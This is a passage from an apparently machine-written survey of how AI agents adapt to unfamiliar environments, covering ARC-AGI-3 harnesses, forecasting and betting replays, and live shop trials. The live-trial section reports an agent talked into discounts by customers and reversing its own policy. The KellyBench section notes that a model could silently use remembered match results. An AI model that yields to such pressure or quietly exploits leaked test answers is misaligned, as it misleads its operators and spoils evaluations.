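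Luo and colleagues read the runs and identified a cause they call in-context locking. An agent settles on an early assumption or habit and keeps to it, exploring only a narrow set of familiar actions. They support this by measuring token entropy, which is how uncertain the model is about the next word it will write. GLM-4.5's entropy fell during a run. But an agent that was working out the rules would also become more certain, so the drop shows locking only when combined with the poor scores and the records of what the agent did.

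The agent did better when the harness deleted everything except the system prompt as the history approached the context limit, then prompted the agent to reread its own notes. This simple change helped more than allowing more steps. It may work by removing old text that the agent has been imitating, though a wrong assumption can survive in the notes.

Neither benchmark changes its rules during a task, so an agent that locks onto the right rule early does well in both.

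### Playing the same game again

Having an agent play the same game repeatedly separates the effect of experience from that of a good opening more directly. Its first attempt reflects what it already knew, and any later gain shows what practice added. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) uses this method with Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game played as a campaign. A standard run is ten attempts at the campaign's first five days.

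The full record of ten attempts is too long to keep, so the harness uses compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a shorter record. Epoch AI encourages agents to take notes because notes are their only way to keep specific information. The harness compacts most models' records at 250,000 tokens. Claude Fable models have a higher limit because they were the only ones that benefited significantly from it.

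As of July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that models improved with practice. Comparing repeated attempts gives stronger evidence about adaptation than the balance from any single run, because neither knowledge of the genre nor a clever opening can produce a gain between the first attempt and the tenth. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the agent may have failed to learn, its notes may have left out what mattered, or luck in the game may have hidden a small gain.

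The result seems to conflict with the 18 simulated applications described in section 4, where saved experience roughly tripled agents' scores. The difference may be due to what the agents had to remember. In the applications they could save facts, such as where a folder was, and in YC-Bench they could list the clients to avoid. A better strategy for a board game is harder to write down and apply, as Guo and colleagues also found with Othello and CircleCat. Agents may therefore be better at saving and reusing facts about a world than at improving how they play in it, but nobody has tested both kinds of learning in the same environment.

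## One benchmark under two harnesses

In the ODYSSEYARENA tasks, the harness dropped the model's earlier reasoning, which may have made the hidden rules harder to find. ARC-AGI-3 better shows how much this matters, because the ARC Prize Foundation has run the same models on the same unfamiliar games under two harnesses, only one of which keeps the reasoning. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% under one harness and nearly 100% under the other.

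### The games

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has up to five keys, sometimes with an undo key or the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win. The player learns little more from the system prompt than that this is a game and the goal is to win.

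Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats each new level as a separate task, because the layout, objects and winning condition often change enough to invalidate what the agent learned. This resembles the rule changes in section 4, except that the agent can see when it has reached a new level, though not which of its old rules still hold.

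The designers left words and cultural symbols out of the games. To check that each game was new, they also compared programs that solve the games. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing models through their providers' servers, and 55 are fully private, for a competition. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the private games are much harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, so scores on different sets are not comparable. A perfect score on the public set can also mean very little, since the foundation released a program that gets one by replaying human moves.

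### How the score works

The score is called relative human action efficiency. If people typically need *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 15, 20, 30 and 44 actions, and an agent takes 40. The baseline is the median player, so *h* is 20 and the agent scores (20/40)² = 25%. At launch the baseline was the second-best player, which would make *h* 15 and the agent's score 14%.

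ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains the change, which came in April 2026. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest action count out of reach, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. The foundation also raised the maximum for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. The two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. (The formula squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%, not 115%. This affects only agents that are faster than the baseline.)

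Later levels count for more, with level 1 weighted 1, level 2 weighted 2 and so on. If an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game, scores 25% on the fourth and then gets stuck, its score for the game is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 21 = 33%

The total score is the average over all games. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a level finished on the last permitted action earns 4%.

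A score of 100% is well above what an average person achieves, because the baseline for each level includes only the people who finished it. In the foundation's data on the public set, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. The foundation says people can solve every game, meaning that at least two testers, usually out of about ten, solved each one.

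### From under 1% to 100%

At launch in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1% on the semi-private games. The table combines scores from the ARC Prize Foundation's pages with figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which describes the foundation's December 4 report. The Provider Adapter is the harness that keeps the model's reasoning. The foundation began reporting scores under both harnesses in September.

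| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

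The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the harness. It is probably an adapter score, because the scores listed there for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match their adapter runs.

GPT-6 Astra's two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs with different reasoning settings, maximum effort for the first and high for the second. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that another widely shared comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, was worse because both the model and the harness had changed. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain for two months.

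The harness can also change which model looks best. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails slightly with the adapters.

ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, tests models in a defined setting, with static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and has nothing to explore. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on it and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 2.6% and 72.4%. Some of that gap may come from the harness, but nobody could have predicted it from the ARC-AGI-2 scores.

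### What the replays showed

Before the scores rose, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the public games. The foundation's staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply the paint. It never connected these observations, and it scored zero.

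The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout, and wasted actions testing ideas from Breakout.

Other failures followed an early success. In ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The real mechanic involved matching shapes and pushing them, but the first level could be cleared with the wrong theory. The second could not, and Opus never recovered. Similarly, the agent in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* won the first level of wa30 on a theory of "pushable boxes" and lost the second by relying on it. Clearing a level is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands the rules.

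According to the foundation, the two models failed differently. Opus quickly settled on a theory, often a false one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to stay with it. In ar25, it identified the mirrored movement, then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

The harness might explain part of GPT-5.5's wandering, since an agent that loses its reasoning after every move has to keep starting again. It is a poor explanation for Opus's errors, because Opus held on to its theories too long. The replays can't show how much the harness mattered, because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the ordinary tests. The foundation instead analysed a separate run designed to draw out more explicit descriptions.

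### Retained reasoning and compaction

OpenAI described the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it replies. After each action, the standard harness deleted this reasoning and kept only the moves, the observations and any brief notes in the model's reply. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Each grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 past grids, though some games last hundreds of moves.

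OpenAI changed two settings: retained reasoning, which keeps the model's earlier private reasoning in its context, and compaction, which summarises old messages instead of dropping them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI gives only the combined result, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed.

The foundation's Provider Adapter uses the same two features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives semi-private scores at every level of reasoning effort.

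| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra hardly needed to reason at length. In the standard harness, it scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the standard harness carries forward, while on low effort it thinks privately and loses the result. If so, the memory problem outweighed the benefit of reasoning. The adapter also raised the score in the bottom row by more than 60 points. There should have been little private reasoning to retain in that case, so compaction may account for much of the gain.

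This comparison is close to the control without memory that section 2 recommended, because the model and games are the same and the main difference is how much the agent remembers. At maximum effort, Astra scored 36 points lower under the standard harness. This is evidence of adaptation, since it shows that a good part of Astra's success depends on what it found out earlier in the game. Removing all memory would presumably lower the score further, because the standard harness still leaves the agent its notes and recent moves.

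The adapter run was also cheaper, costing about $315 per game across the 55 games at maximum effort, compared with $475 in the standard harness. Human testers received about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they finished.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. This measure of efficiency doesn't count reasoning. The foundation found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected efficiency to still separate people from AI, even in games that AI could finish.

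### Rules written as a program

A harness can also prescribe how the agent learns. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the game's rules as a program. The model first decides which cells form objects and which of their properties to track. It then writes code that predicts how each action changes the objects, tests the predictions against the record of play, and uses the program to plan.

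For example, a blue square might move up whenever the agent presses the first key, so the model writes that rule into its program. Later the square stays put because a grey cell is above it. The prediction fails, and the model adds an exception for grey cells. Once the program reproduces everything seen so far, the agent can try thousands of sequences of moves inside it and play only the best one. The trials inside the program don't count as actions.

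This works well when the same action in the same state always has the same result, because one failed prediction is then enough to reject a rule. *Memento 3* (2026), which also has agents keep rules as runnable code, describes the effect in terms of probability. Suppose an agent gives three possible rules probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a new observation contradicts the first. The other two keep their three-to-two ratio and rise to 60% and 40%.

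GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the standard harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, and 95.4% with Schema. A mix of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99.0% with Schema. The Schema scores are somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the higher score, whereas a person who takes the test gets one attempt.

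It is also unclear how much a harness developed on public games will help elsewhere. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

A strong model may not need to be told to write the rules as code. A harness called PRO-LONG keeps the full history in a log outside the context and lets the model retrieve parts of it and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra used it to write a program for navigation, then others for combat, predicting patrols, and checking its predictions against what happened. Strands Agents, whose own harness uses this approach, reports that PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema while using a sixth to a quarter as many tokens.

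### Learning through context and files

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in the foundation's 2026 competition built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a smaller, open model. The entry had nine hours on a single graphics card and no internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game with short batches of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the context window fills up and a new one begins. The entry does no training on the test games.

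This system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which despite its name does not use the 25 public games. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the final ranking with 72.56%. So an agent can learn a good deal about unfamiliar games without changing its weights during play. But the score reflects more than notes and files. One of Frieder's two chosen submissions switched after six hours to weights trained earlier by reinforcement learning, and Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

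An agent may not need its full history either. ARC Prize describes an earlier Tufa Labs entry, The Duck, which won one of the competition's first milestone prizes with a small Qwen model. Much like the standard harness, The Duck continually discards its oldest messages, but it can write code. The team found that adding hand-made tools lowered its performance.

These agents learn within a game, but there is less evidence that they carry anything useful from one game to the next. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a harness raised the share of ARC-AGI-3 levels that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved from 25.8% to 65.8%. The model did exactly as well with the harness when the experimenters wiped its stored experience, so the gain came from a better way of playing rather than from that experience. This fits Epoch AI's finding that models barely improved with practice at a board game.

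### A memory handicap or a fair test

OpenAI thinks the low scores mostly reflected the harness. Its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning, so a test that deletes it is a poor guide to how they perform in use. ARC Prize thinks the standard harness supplies everything an agent needs to solve the games, as long as the agent decides for itself what to write down. It argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve them under those conditions, and that a common interface makes models from different companies comparable.

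The foundation also worries that scores from a special harness measure the ingenuity of whoever built it. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, if testers report them along with the cost. He therefore concedes much of OpenAI's point, but the two sides still disagree over which of the two scores matters more.

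The gains from changing the harness clearly show that the handicap was real, and so does a finding in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the original system prompt, GPT and Gemini models replied with only an action, so they wrote no notes for the harness to carry forward. The foundation made the prompt more explicit but did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, so the GPT and Gemini scores from the spring are probably too low.

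But the handicap can't explain all of the low scores. Claude models did write notes, and Claude Opus 4.6 still scored only 0.5%. Even with both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. Later models did much better with the handicap still in place, partly because they took better notes. Astra developed a compact shorthand for the state of a game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Both the models and the harness were limiting scores, and better models depended less on the harness.

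The adapter score seems the better guide to how an agent will perform in practice and is also the fairer comparison with people. The foundation says human testers and models received the same information, but people remember what they were thinking one move ago. The standard score measures the narrower skill of recognizing what will matter later and writing it down. That skill would be useful in an open world, where a run can exceed any context window.

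### Novel but not open

In its report on Astra, ARC Prize cautions that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The player has never seen the games' rules, but a world with unfamiliar rules can still be a defined setting in most other respects.

Each level has one goal, which the agent has to discover but does not have to choose. The world does not change while the agent thinks. Most of the games show the whole board, although *Memento 3* notes that the last level of ls20 hides whatever is far from the player. Agents can reset a level, and some games let them undo a move. The designers intended people to be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes.

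Determinism matters most for harnesses in which the agent writes rules as code. If 1% of moves failed at random, a correct program would match a record of 100 moves only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The agent would have to weigh evidence instead of discarding a program after one failed prediction, which would take many more actions.

Astra's results are still strong evidence that a language agent can adapt to novelty. Astra had never seen the semi-private games, and it could hardly have finished nearly all of them in so few moves without working out their rules. Training on similar games may have helped. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, and developers have had the public games since March. Such practice would make a model better at this kind of game, but the model would still have to discover what each new game required.

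The same model did less well in the more open setting of Vending-Bench 2, where it earned about a quarter of what a strong human strategy is estimated to earn. But a simulated year of business is also much longer than a puzzle game, so openness may not be the only reason for the difference.

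## Replays of real events

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 and Vending-Bench chose the rules of their worlds and most of the events in them. *FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) argues that such worlds imperfectly represent how society changes. Live trials are more realistic, but they are slow and expensive, and nobody can repeat them exactly. It therefore proposes replaying real events in the order they happened. A replay contains surprises that no designer thought of, and every agent faces the same ones.

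Replays are limited because the agent can't affect the recorded events. Suppose somebody recorded a year of sales at a real shop and replayed it to an agent. If the agent charged $3 for a drink that really sold for $2, the record would not show how many customers would still have bought it. The experimenter would have to guess, so the world would again be partly invented. Replays therefore suit tasks such as forecasting, in which the agent's actions don't affect what happens.

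### Three months of news

A FutureSim run starts on 24 December 2025. The agent gets 330 questions whose answers became known between 1 January and 28 March 2026, such as who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. It can search about 7.1 million news articles, and another 244,000 arrive day by day. The environment itself provides only two actions, submitting or revising a forecast and advancing to the next day. Revising is optional, so the agent has to decide which questions deserve attention and when. Once a question resolves, the agent sees the answer and its own score.

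A language model generated the questions from Al Jazeera articles. More than 10,000 articles produced only 330 usable questions, partly because answers often become clear before anybody announces them. One discarded question was which country a health agency would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. The agency named Mexico in January, but GPT-5.5 judged that public evidence had already made the answer clear in November 2025.

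Search engines can also return information from after the requested date. In a trial with the Brave search service, an agent asked for results up to 30 January and received a page that listed the medallists of an Olympic ski race held in February. FutureSim therefore uses a fixed archive and blocks the live web. The events it replays also happened after the tested models' knowledge cutoffs, so the answers were not in their training data.

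### The Brier skill score

For each question, the agent can name up to five possible answers and give each a probability, as long as the total is no more than 1. The Brier skill score is

BSS = 1 − Σ (*p*(*o*) − *y*(*o*))²

where *p*(*o*) is the probability the agent gave to answer *o*, and *y*(*o*) is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The sum covers every answer the agent named, plus the right one if the agent left it out, with a probability of 0. Three cases show how it works:

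- The agent gives 0.6 to the right answer and 0.3 to a wrong one: 1 − (0.6 − 1)² − 0.3² = 0.75.
- The agent abstains: 1 − (0 − 1)² = 0.
- The agent gives 0.75 to a wrong answer and names no other: 1 − 0.75² − (0 − 1)² = −0.56.

An agent gets its highest expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. Suppose it believes an answer has a 60% chance of being right and names only that answer, with probability *p*. Its expected score is 1.2*p* − *p*², which is highest at *p* = 0.6, where it equals 0.36. Claiming certainty (*p* = 1) would lower the expected score to 0.2.

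An agent with accurate probabilities can expect a score of at least zero no matter how little it knows, because it can give every answer a low probability. A clearly negative average therefore indicates overconfidence as well as ignorance.

### Results and the effect of the harness

Goel and colleagues ran each of five models three times in its recommended harness. GPT-5.5 did best, with its top answer correct on 25% of questions. The three models whose weights anyone can download (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus) had negative Brier skill scores, which means they would have done better by submitting nothing.

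An accuracy of 25% is better than it sounds, because the agent has to come up with the possible answers itself. For 229 of the 330 questions, no run by any of the top four models gave the right answer, and some of those questions may have been close to unpredictable. No group of people answered the full set, so it is hard to say what a good score would be. A few questions matched bets on the prediction market Polymarket. GPT-5.5 was ahead of the market on the Super Bowl winner but well behind it on a Grammy award and a British by-election.

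GPT-5.5 was also overconfident. In 27% of the cases where its final top choice was wrong, it had given that choice a probability of at least 0.5. GLM 5.1 did this in under 4% of cases, but it revised its forecasts less than any other model and so gained little from the news.

The researchers then built their own harness. It clears the agent's context every day, makes the agent update its notes before moving on, and stores notes on particular questions separately from general lessons. With it, the open-weight models became considerably more accurate, and their Brier skill scores rose above zero. This supports the rival view from section 1 that poor harnesses cause part of the gap. But the new prompt also included instructions for how agents should organise their work, starting with the questions due to resolve the next day, so some of the improvement may have come from people making a decision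 that FutureSim otherwise leaves to the agent.

### Better news or better forecasting

Every model's accuracy rose over the simulated months. The average always includes all 330 questions, so a changing mix of questions cannot explain the rise. But each question gets easier as its date approaches. An agent whose forecasting skill did not improve between December and March would still become more accurate by reading about who had dropped out of an election. Revising a belief in response to news is a useful form of adaptation, but it differs from learning to forecast better.

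The paper separates the two only in part. The most relevant evidence comes from running GPT-5.5 in four ways.

| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| News arrives daily and the agent revises its forecasts | 24.8% |
| No news after the first day | 17.9% |
| Each question asked separately, one day before it resolves | 31.2% |
| The same, but with a single search per question | about half of 31.2% |

Accuracy was about seven points lower without fresh news. The agent in that run kept revising its forecasts and grew more confident without new evidence, until its Brier skill score was negative. It presumably still saw the answers to resolved questions, since the experiment removed only the news. If so, weeks of feedback did not make it more cautious.

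The third row resembles the fresh-agent control from section 2. An agent with no experience of the simulation, given the latest news, was more accurate than one that had been forecasting for up to three months, but its Brier skill score was not significantly better because it spread its probabilities poorly. So there is no sign that experience gave an overall advantage. But the comparison is unfair to the experienced agent, which had to divide its attention among hundreds of questions while the fresh one considered each separately. A fairer control would start a fresh agent partway through the simulation, with all the remaining questions and the same budget.

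Another check would compare forecasts made equally far in advance. If agents learn to forecast, their forecasts made a week before a question resolves should be more accurate in March than in January. But only 122 questions resolved in January and 116 in March. At an accuracy of about 25%, the difference would have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so the check could reliably detect only a large improvement.

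The researchers also started all five models from the same poor first forecasts, made by Qwen3.6 Plus, to compare how well the models revise forecasts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen3.6 Plus hardly improved. GPT-5.5's lead in the main results therefore seems to come in large part from its better first forecasts, which reflect the knowledge it started with.

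None of the five agents raised its score back to zero, although the harness showed them that their resolved forecasts were scoring below zero. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents were anchored to the bad starting forecasts. The harness may be partly responsible, because its standard prompt instructed agents not to redo a forecast from scratch without specific new evidence. An agent that inherited a bad forecast and found no new information about it was following that instruction when it left the forecast unchanged.

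### Notes as help and as hazard

Three models did worse when they could no longer save and retrieve notes. Agents used notes to keep evidence, earlier reasoning and lessons from resolved questions. When a search returned weak or stale articles, an agent with notes was more likely to keep a sensible earlier estimate, while one without them might switch to a plausible but unsupported answer.

But agents of every kind sometimes treated their own old notes as settled fact, which led to overconfident mistakes. An early guess about a candidate's chances could become a premise for later forecasts. Errors built up similarly in Sinha and colleagues' running totals. The FutureSim paper does not count how often old notes caused such mistakes, but notes helped on average.

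The memory test also does not separate the effect of learning from the effect of having news, because the notes contained both general lessons and evidence about particular questions. The custom harness stores the two separately, so researchers could delete only the general lessons and see whether the forecasts got worse.

### Bets with consequences

A FutureSim agent can revise a bad forecast the next day with little penalty. Mistakes matter more in *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which replays the 2023–24 English Premier League season and has agents bet on it. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent sees the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds, and it can build statistical models from three decades of results. It must place at least one bet. The bets change how much money the agent has left but not the odds or the matches, and an agent that loses everything cannot recover.

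The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, which gives the share of its money that a bettor should stake for the fastest long-run growth:

*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*

Here *p* is the chance of winning and *r* is the profit per pound staked. If a winning bet doubles the stake, *r* is 1, and an agent that puts its chances at 55% should stake 10% of its money. If its real chances are 50%, it should stake nothing. An agent that overestimated its chances by these five percentage points once per matchday and won 60 of its 120 bets would finish with 1.1⁶⁰ × 0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 55% of its starting money.

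All five models lost money on average over five runs.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Losing to bookmakers is weak evidence of a failure to adapt. The odds included a margin of about 5%, and this betting market is one of the hardest to beat. A person with two years' experience of building football models made 5.1%, but placed only 39 bets and estimated that the strategy would lose money 38% of the time. An agent that staked a penny on every matchday would have lost at most £1.20 of its £220, a better result than any model's average.

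The records of what agents did are more informative. Three teams had just been promoted to the league, and one of them, Luton, did not appear in 30 years of league data. In one run, GLM-5 realised that its apparent advantage on Luton was an error and stopped betting on the team, but it kept betting freely on the other two promoted teams. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct Kelly function to size its bets but never used it, then accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on one match. In one of its runs, GPT-5.4 concluded from its results that it could not beat the market and switched to penny bets, an adaptation that would look the same as timidity if judged only by the final balance.

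Grady and colleagues report that runs in which the agent kept adapting lost 11% on average, while runs with a fixed strategy lost 70%. The adaptive runs they describe came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the difference may just reflect stronger models. The paper is also inconsistent about how common fixed strategies were. They write that most runs never updated their statistical model, but their table of failures lists only 7 of 25.

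Some of the losses came from agents not knowing what a good strategy looks like. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the criteria experts had written to grade strategies, its average loss over three runs was only 0.7%. Results varied too widely for three runs to measure the gain. An agent that had learned the same things from its own losses would not have needed the criteria.

### How long a replay stays useful

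All five models' training data extends past the end of the 2023–24 season, so it could include the match results. During one run, GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley but decided to rely on its statistical model. The instructions required agents to follow a rule-based strategy, and the researchers saw no sign that any agent exploited remembered results. Models that lost this much can't have gained much from remembering them, but a stronger model might use them without any visible sign.

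FutureSim avoids this problem only for a while. A model trained on news from early 2026 may know the answers to its questions, so newer models need newer questions. Their scores would be comparable with GPT-5.5's only if somebody also ran GPT-5.5 on the new questions. That would be expensive, since a single KellyBench run with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published scores on either benchmark for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The results above are for models from spring 2026, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

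### Live trials

In a live trial, people respond to what the agent does. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over a messaging service, but the shop lost money. Customers soon learned to talk it into discounts. One customer pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

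Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went better and that weeks with a loss became rare. But Anthropic had replaced the model with newer ones, rewritten the instructions and added tools, including one that showed what each item had cost. The customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. This made the agent's world easier, a problem discussed in section 2, and nobody can rerun the first phase with the same customers to see how much that mattered. Anthropic believes that making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them was one of the most effective changes. That seems plausible, but Anthropic did not test this change separately.

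Andon Labs has since started larger trials. In April 2026 it put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona had ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, saying Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of it. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café was still unprofitable in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Mona's memory is a likely cause of the losses, but a human manager might also have failed with the same café.

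An agent called Luna manages a shop in San Francisco, handling hiring, stock and pricing while human staff serve customers (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself and needed a reminder, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Forgetting a rule in the shop has consequences that it would not have in a replay, so nobody should repeat the event there just to find out how often Luna forgets.

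| | FutureSim | KellyBench | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is real | News and outcomes | Matches and odds | Customers, goods and money |
| What the agent's actions change | Its forecasts and score | Its money | Stock, prices and customers' behaviour |
| Could the model know the outcome? | No, for the models tested | Probably | No |
| Same events for every agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runs per model | 3 | 5 | One continuing trial |

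The last column is the most realistic, but real conditions can be unusual. Claudius's customers worked for the company that made it, and many of them were trying to trick it. An agent that learned to refuse every discount there might lose good customers in an ordinary shop.
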